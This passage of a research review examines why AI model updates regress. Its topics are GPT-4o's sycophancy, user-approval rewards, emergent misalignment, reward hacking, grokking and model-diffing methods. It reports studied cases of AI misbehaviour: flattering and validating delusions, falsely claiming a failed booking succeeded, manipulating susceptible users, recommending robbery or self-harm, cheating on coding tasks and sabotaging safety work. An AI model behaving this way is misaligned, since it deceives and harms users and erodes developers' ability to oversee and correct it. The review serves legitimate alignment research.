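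OpenAI has not published a comparison of repeated training runs for GPT-4o. The version it restored in April 2025 was reportedly sycophantic too, which suggests a shared cause, but two versions are a small sample, and both may have inherited the fault from training they had in common. The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo's laziness is even weaker, because outsiders have only one released model per date and no reruns. Aider's benchmark showed that the April 2024 version left out more code than the November one, but another training run on the same data might have produced a model that left out less.

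## Studies of user ratings: whether approval signals reward flattery

If every retrained copy of a model flattered its users, the rewards would be an obvious place to look for the cause. OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's flattery on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to the model's rewards. But a reward based on approval encourages flattery only if people rate flattering answers higher, and OpenAI said only that they sometimes do.

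Before the GPT-4o episode, researchers already suspected that approval signals could reward flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) as evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. A reward model trained on such preferences could teach a chatbot to agree with users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that it was less clear how much sycophancy came from this training and how much was already present in the pre-training text.

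### Flattery compared with criticism

The best-known experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when the forum had judged the poster to be wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. One person had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply, according to The Decoder, explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

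The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. The second also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

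| | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, by 6% to 9% in the first experiment and the live chat. They liked it better even though it made them less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

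The effect on quality ratings is real but fairly small. The confidence interval for the live chat implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen sycophantic chat would be rated higher than a randomly chosen critical one about 59% of the time. Sycophancy would therefore be a poor predictor of any one person's rating, but reinforcement learning can draw on a huge number of ratings, so a small, consistent advantage can add up.

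People didn't seem to know they were rewarding flattery. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Asking raters to prefer honest answers might therefore not help much, because they may believe the flattering answer is the honest one.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared flattery only with disapproval. In the live chat, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone could reasonably prefer the first model to the second but prefer a balanced answer to either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval.

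### Flattery compared with neutral answers

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to have short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one challenged the user's views. All three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third or so expected by chance.

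People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but their ratings of how informative the two were did not differ detectably. A reward based on which chatbot people want to keep using would therefore favour flattery even if flattery made the advice no better.

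OpenAI first said GPT-4o had become flattering because the company paid too much attention to short-term feedback, but users may still favor a flattering chatbot after weeks of use. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those with the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the others did. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. A developer would have to ask about users' lives as well as the chatbot to notice this difference.

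### Whether extra flattery earns extra approval

Ordinary chatbots already tend to agree with people, so one that refuses to take a side is not much like them. Naveed and Fain therefore compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, to flatter mildly, or to flatter strongly. In a test where a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary model on 59.6%, and the strongly flattering one on 8.7%.

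Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary model by 0.64 points for satisfaction, 0.78 for respect and 0.52 for trust. But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on any of these measures.

This is a problem for the simplest explanation of the April 2025 update, that users rewarded an already sycophantic model for becoming more flattering. The ordinary model in this study agreed with users' stated views between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral, so users may already have been giving it most of the approval that flattery can produce. Such ratings would discourage a developer from making the model franker but wouldn't clearly encourage making it more flattering.

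Only about 50 people used each version, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. A company with hundreds of millions of users can detect much smaller differences. Instructions to flatter are also a crude substitute for training, which can select for the particular kinds of flattery people like.

The instructions changed both the model's manner and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in their first experiment, and a warm, humanlike style did not significantly change how people rated the quality of a reply. This suggests that agreement itself matters, at least when people are discussing their own conflicts.

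### Ratings of real Claude conversations

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching and may rate a chatbot differently than they would at home. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI says it added this kind of data to GPT-4o's reward.

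The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 look for conversations that could disempower the user by distorting their beliefs or by leaving a moral judgment or personal decision to the AI. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's theory that relatives and government agencies were stalking them, or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word. Such cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had a severe potential to distort beliefs. Among conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism.

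Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. When there were signs of actual harm, ratings were still above average if the transcript suggested that the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average if the user had acted on the AI's advice or judgment against their own values. Users in the latter group often expressed regret. So thumbs ratings can penalize a harm the user notices during the conversation, but not a false belief the user still holds.

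These results are correlational, and people who seek validation may also give higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not know how the same person would have rated a franker answer, and few users rate anything. Disempowerment is also broader than sycophancy, because a model can make someone's decision for them without flattering them. But the pattern held across subject areas, and the experiments, which randomly assigned people to chatbots, had similar results. Together, these findings are good evidence that users often approve more of agreeable answers, but not that their approval keeps rising as flattery becomes more extreme.

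The researchers also tested an alternative to raw thumbs ratings, a preference model (a reward model trained on which of two answers people prefer) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. This preference model was therefore a less harmful guide than the thumbs ratings appear to be, but it would have done little to counteract those ratings if Anthropic had added them to the reward.

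### How small changes in a reward can cause a sudden regression

As the earlier example of three changes showed, adjustments to a reward that are harmless separately can favour flattery together. They can also make a model's behaviour change suddenly. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.80 on the primary reward and 0.60 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.65 and 0.85. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If approval has weight $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the candid answer's lead is

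$$L = (1-w)(0.80-0.65) - w(0.85-0.60) = 0.15 - 0.4w.$$

Raising $w$ from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the candid answer ahead, but raising it to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.01.

A difference of 0.01 sounds too small to matter, but it can have a large effect on what the model writes. Developers often penalize a model during training for moving too far from its starting point. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and there are no others to consider, the best trade-off between the reward and this penalty gives the flattering answer a probability of

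$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The table gives the result for a weak penalty and for one ten times as strong.

| Weight of approval | Candid answer's lead | Flattering answers, $\beta = 0.01$ | Flattering answers, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 5% | 43% |
| 0.4 | −0.01 | 73% | 52% |

With the weak penalty, the first change raises the share of flattering answers from almost nothing to 5%, which a developer might overlook or tolerate. The second change is no bigger, but it raises the share to 73%. Training works the same way throughout, so a sudden regression is poor evidence for the mechanism-change reading. Ordinary training can produce one when a reward passes a tipping point. With the strong penalty, there is no sudden jump, but the model flatters people fairly often even when the candid answer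 has the higher reward.

The primary reward gives some protection against flattery because it scores the candid answer higher. If it were neutral between the two, as Anthropic's preference model roughly was about disempowering answers, the flattering answer would lead by $0.25w$, so any weight on approval would favour flattery.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. These simulated users gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

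At first, harmful answers could earn high ratings from every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, it had to book travel with a tool that failed. It learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings when told about it.

The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. A short background description of each user suggested that these few were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the rest could think for themselves. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users' harmful wishes and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible, as long as something distinguished them from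 the rest.

It may seem surprising that 2% of users could have this effect when the other 98% rewarded good behaviour. But suppose that a harmful answer earns 1 from a susceptible user and 0 from anyone else, and that a good answer earns the reverse. If a share $g$ of users are susceptible, the average rewards are

$$R_{\text{always good}} = 1 - g, \qquad R_{\text{targeted}} = 1.$$

With $g = 0.02$, targeting raises the average reward by only 0.02, but in a conversation with a susceptible user, the harmful answer scores one point higher. If the model can recognize such conversations, it can change its behaviour there without losing reward from other users.

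Ordinary tests missed most of this. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks from the 2023 paper and one for toxic language. Even the models trained with only susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. Testing random conversations could also miss the harm. At that 2% rate, a sample of 50 conversations would include no susceptible user 36% of the time, and even a model that harmed every susceptible user would do so in only 2% of conversations on average.

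The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even at up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but once the filter caught its lies, the booking model learned to talk people out of their trips. A developer who relied on the benchmarks or looked only for lies might have concluded that the problem was solved.

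Another language model could still detect the worst behaviour, the harmful therapy conversations, when given examples like those used in training, though it was less reliable at detecting subtler manipulation. An outside tester, unlike the developer, usually doesn't have those examples.

The experiments used only simulated users, some of which the researchers concede were unrealistic. They repeated the main experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of these, with 27 billion parameters, is also small by current standards. The most important questions are whether some real users reward harmful answers and whether a model can recognize those users. The Claude ratings suggest that some do reward them, since people who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would also have many clues about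 who it was talking to.

This experiment makes it harder to use a regression that tests missed as evidence for the strong form of the mechanism-change reading. The model lost a good disposition from its earlier training, and its behaviour on standard tests hardly changed. Those are two of the three things the strong form requires, but a bad reward was enough to cause both. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a general gain in capability displaced the old disposition. Before treating such a regression as evidence for the strong form, we should check whether any group of users had been rewarding it.

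GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 affected more than a few susceptible users, but it may have been worse for some people than for others. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the model's answers and ratings across different kinds of users.

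## Training experiments: narrow training with broad or sudden effects

Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to harm the few simulated users who rewarded it for doing so, and kept treating everyone else well. In other experiments, training had broader or more sudden effects. Some models that learned one narrow bad habit began to misbehave on unrelated questions, and some networks' performance jumped after a long period without apparent change. These results show that training can change a model in ways its developer didn't intend. They alone don't establish the strong form of the mechanism-change reading, in which a gain in capability displaced a good disposition.

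### Grokking

The clearest example of a network switching mechanisms is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly learns the general rule. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that this sometimes happens in small networks trained on arithmetic.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly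 100%.

By then the network was adding by rotation. It turned each number into an angle, added the angles, and gave each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. If the five terms count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. The researchers checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while deleting everything else made it slightly better.

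Knowing the final mechanism let the researchers look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. From then until pass 9,400, the rotation method gradually took over, although the network's errors on both training and test pairs hardly changed. The visible jump came after that, as the network lost what it had memorized. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably caused this loss, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorization. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never learned the rule.

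So the network's mechanism was changing for about 8,000 passes, and an ordinary test would have shown almost no sign of it. This is a real example of a change that is possible under the mechanism-change reading. But the network lost nothing worth keeping. The new method gave the same answers on the training pairs and better ones elsewhere, so capability rose, and the network had no good disposition that the new method could displace.

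It would also be hard to watch for such a change in a chatbot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, notes that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions. A developer deciding whether to release an update has no finished mechanism to look for. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures can't predict when the jump will come, and that larger models use many more circuits to do much harder tasks.

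### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

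The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance.

The most important control used nearly the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the code alone did not cause it. One explanation is that careless or malicious code is evidence about the kind of assistant who would write it, and the model learns to behave like that assistant everywhere.

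The control may not work for every model, though. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version, the supposedly harmless educational version led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested other kinds of bad data. They trained GPT-4o on good or bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with three random seeds for each dataset. Bad advice in each subject produced broad misalignment, and good advice didn't. When a user needed money quickly, the first suggestion from a model trained only on incorrect car advice was to rob a bank.

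They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, even though a score contains much less information than a written example. Of their experiments, this is the closest to an update with a badly chosen reward, although a developer would rarely choose one this bad.

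These results suggest that misspecification doesn't fully explain bad updates. It explains where the fault came from, but not why the model recommended robbery, which nobody had rewarded. A developer who checked only whether the reward favoured bad car advice would have greatly underestimated the damage.

Models can also become misaligned when the training signal isn't faulty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted answers caused some too. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on benign text written by people.

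A possible explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. If so, a model can lose a good disposition without anyone rewarding a bad one. That is an exception to the misspecification reading, but it supports the strong form of the mechanism-change reading only if a gain in capability caused the loss. Wang and colleagues' models became slightly incoherent.

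### Whether capability rose

Domingues and colleagues measured capability and misalignment together. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour and left out any question from the subject the model had trained on. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after, its shift was

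$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. For example, a model that deceived in 60% of cases before training and 77% after would have a shift of about 0.43. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Overall shift | Sycophancy shift | Change in capability | Change in coherent answers |
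|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.116 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

No model became much more capable, and the one with the largest shift lost the most capability. Its score may exaggerate how misaligned it became, because a less competent model can give worse answers without any change in disposition. So gains in capability didn't cause these shifts, and misalignment can spread without them. But there was little reason to expect training on bad advice to make a model more capable, so the experiment didn't test what happens when capability rises.

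The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but the result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the method. The researchers trained small add-ons to the model's weights, and in 48 of its 64 layers these add-ons didn't change the part that passes information between words. The study also trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

The eight questions researchers usually ask missed some of the changes. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions, yet their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the eight questions, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour. The eight questions did not cover these behaviours, but ordinary tests that did cover them detected the changes.

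### How sudden the change is

Turner and colleagues (2025) studied when misalignment appears during training. They used a very small add-on, called a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, b a^{\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two vectors being trained and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a square matrix 5,120 numbers wide, this means training about 10,000 numbers instead of 26 million. With so few numbers, it is possible to follow the direction of the change from step to step. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes their main result as a transition in which the model learns the direction for misalignment over a narrow range of training steps.

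In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this transition. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. To find sudden turns, they compared the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps before and after. They found a sharp turn around step 200 of the first phase, but no similar turn in the later phases. Across all of training, such turns didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

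The model also seemed to recover quickly, but this depended largely on the length of its training examples. Initially, about 40 examples of safe advice restored its behaviour, and it then resisted becoming misaligned again. The researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned a second time.

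Other evidence points to a more gradual change. Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases misalignment grew smoothly as models fitted their bad training data more closely. They tried several schedules for speeding up and slowing down training, and none gave a model that had learned the bad advice equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. Nadaf found that the very first training step on insecure code already made misaligned answers more likely. (So did a first step on harmless chat, which makes this measure hard to interpret on its own.)

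Counting misaligned answers with a cutoff can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and training lowers the average steadily from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20. The share of misaligned answers would rise from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%, which would look like a sudden transition on a graph.

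A sudden regression is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in mechanism, as the earlier example of a reward passing a tipping point showed. Users also see only the released versions of a model, so even a slow change during training would look abrupt to them.

### From cheating on code to other misconduct

Developers don't usually train models on deliberately bad advice, but they do sometimes set coding tasks that a model can pass by cheating. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes a 2025 study of such cheating by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying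 to sabotage safety work.

This result is more worrying than the experiments with insecure code, because this kind of faulty signal could easily occur by accident. It is also the best evidence for the mechanism-change reading, since the model's conduct got worse at about the same time as it got better at earning reward. But the tasks rewarded cheating, so misspecification explains why the model learned to cheat. We also can't tell how often a model would discover these cheats without first reading about them.

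Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model deceived people more and was more willing to sabotage oversight, but it gave no misaligned answers on their main test.

The Anthropic researchers reduced the spread by changing the instructions the model saw during training. In inoculation prompting, as this method is known, a developer tells the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave when nobody asks it to. As with Betley and colleagues' security course, the model produced much the same bad output in training but generalized differently depending on the context. Two developers with the same faulty reward could therefore end up with models that behave very differently, and auditing the reward scores alone wouldn't show which model had the worse problem.

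### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If alignment usually generalized poorly, training a model to behave well in one area should do little to improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2026. They wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded answers that showed them. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in otherwise standard reinforcement learning. They also trained a comparison model on only the standard data, using the same amount of computing power.

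The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that the researchers hadn't used in training. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter experiment, all the new conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On a set of impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. (Its score on a general test of emergent misalignment rose from 0.84 to 0.88, which could be chance.)

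The reward mattered more than the topic of the conversations. Rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved results on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten. This supports the idea behind the misspecification reading, that a developer can substantially change a model's disposition by changing what it rewards.

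The improvements didn't make the model less capable. It scored 4.7 points higher than the comparison model on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software engineering tasks. Refusals can't explain all of the gains either. The model refused more often, in 23.9% of alignment tests compared with 13.2%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

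On tests built from real ChatGPT use, the average gain was only 3.6 points. The researchers also acknowledge that tests on different subjects may still measure the same underlying honesty. If so, the model had to generalize less than the change of subject suggests. Still, health conversations and coding tasks are quite different, and these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment training teaches a model only the cases it covers. They don't contradict Soares, because his claim is about far more capable systems.

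### Learning from stories about AI

Good behaviour spread less reliably when OpenAI tried to teach it with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment with midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents describing AIs that chose to behave well. A second model got documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

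The models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. But on five of seven chat tests, the model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs did about equally well. The model that had read about bad AIs behaved better on one of the other two. All three models had similar average scores on tests where they acted as agents.

So this kind of alignment training didn't carry over very far. But the documents' lessons about bad behaviour didn't carry over either, so the result doesn't suggest that bad dispositions generalize better than good ones. OpenAI tried only one kind of document and thinks the amount may have been too small.

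More surprisingly, the models' scores rose during the later training in every chat test except one about blackmail, even though that training was meant only to improve reasoning. If gains in skill usually displaced good dispositions, we would expect these scores to fall. This is probably the most direct evidence here against the strong form of the mechanism-change reading, but it isn't conclusive. Reasoning training may have made the models better at recognizing tests, which OpenAI didn't control for, and the models had no safety training to lose.

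### How far the experiments apply to updates

Most of the harmful experiments used only bad examples, while a real update mixes many kinds of data. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the share of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was bad, but with code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were bad. These aren't safe limits for a real update, because the experiment with beneficial traits changed a model's behaviour using only 5% of its training data, and a faulty reward might make behaviour worse with a similarly small share.

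Later training might also repair the damage. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5% but left the model more likely to write insecure code. Real post-training contains far more good examples than this, so broad misalignment may rarely survive it. However, Rao and colleagues' result with answer lengths suggests that some quick recoveries may be less complete than they look.

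Some repairs may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which treated models passed standard evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain triggers. A developer could mistake such a model for a safe one. This comes close to the hidden change the strong form describes, but the misalignment originally came from bad training data.

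The dataset most relevant to GPT-4o's flattery in Domingues and colleagues' study consisted of sycophantic answers. Models trained on it also showed more of other bad behaviours, with an average shift of 0.33. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4o went from flattering people to validating delusions and encouraging anger without users rewarding each of those behaviours, much as the goblin habit of OpenAI's models had spread. But ordinary ratings are a much weaker training signal than thousands of uniformly sycophantic examples. If the April update had this effect, GPT-4o should also have become worse at things unrelated to pleasing users, such as avoiding discrimination. OpenAI could test the versions from before and after the update, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

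## Comparing a model's internals before and after training

The mechanism-change reading makes a claim about how each version of GPT-4o produced its answers, which even that comparison wouldn't show. Researchers can now examine part of a model's mechanism directly through model diffing, which compares the internal representations of two versions of a model to find what training changed.

### How researchers compare two versions

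As a language model reads text, each layer of its network represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list seldom means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each list $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the space of possible activations, and $f_i$ is how strongly the text activates that direction. For any given text, $f_i$ is zero for nearly every $i$. Each direction is called a feature. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most. One feature might respond to legal language and another to sarcasm.

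In the simplest comparison, researchers run both versions on the same prompts, average each $f_i$, and list the features whose averages grew or shrank most. To test whether a feature affects behaviour, they then steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of $d_i$ in its activations while it generates text.

If the autoencoder learned its dictionary from the old version, it has no entry for anything that training created. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, proposed training the dictionary further along with the model and looking for entries that change. Another option is a crosscoder, which Anthropic's researchers describe in their online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. It learns a single dictionary from both models at once, and each feature gets one direction in model A and another in model B. The relative length of the two,

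$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|},$$

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for a feature found only in A.

A crosscoder can easily miss real differences between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that its training favours shared features because they help it describe both models. They compared two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had directions in Qwen, typically about an eighth as long as those in Llama. To address this, they reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model. In a synthetic test with known answers, this found more of the real differences but usually gave more false alarms too. Early crosscoders also labelled many features as exclusive to one model when both models had them,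 so a feature that looks new needs checking before it counts as evidence of a changed mechanism.

A persona vector needs no dictionary. Researchers collect activations from responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and from responses that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) credits them with showing that steering along such a vector can control sycophancy. Jiralerspong and Bricken extracted a sycophancy vector from Llama and used their crosscoder to translate it into Qwen's activations, where it produced very similar flattery. So the two companies' models represented sycophancy similarly enough for the vector to be translated between them.

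A developer could use the same vector to check an update, by measuring how far the average activations on a fixed set of prompts had moved along it:

$$s = \frac{(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}) \cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

This is cheap, but it can only detect traits that someone has already thought of.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

The most detailed published comparison for an OpenAI model is the June 2025 study by Wang and colleagues of why training on bad advice made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's pre-training data. They then ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 most promising features from those whose activation had grown most.

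Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of its answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out. Adding them made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. This is much better evidence that the features cause misalignment than the fact that they grew during training. The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

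The table compares steering with the toxic persona feature to actual training on obviously wrong health advice. Higher scores are worse.

| Behaviour | Original GPT-4o | Steered with toxic persona | Trained on bad health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0% | 57% | 60% |
| Illegal recommendations | 0% | 54% | 96% |
| Invented facts | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Factual errors | 0% | 0% | 84% |

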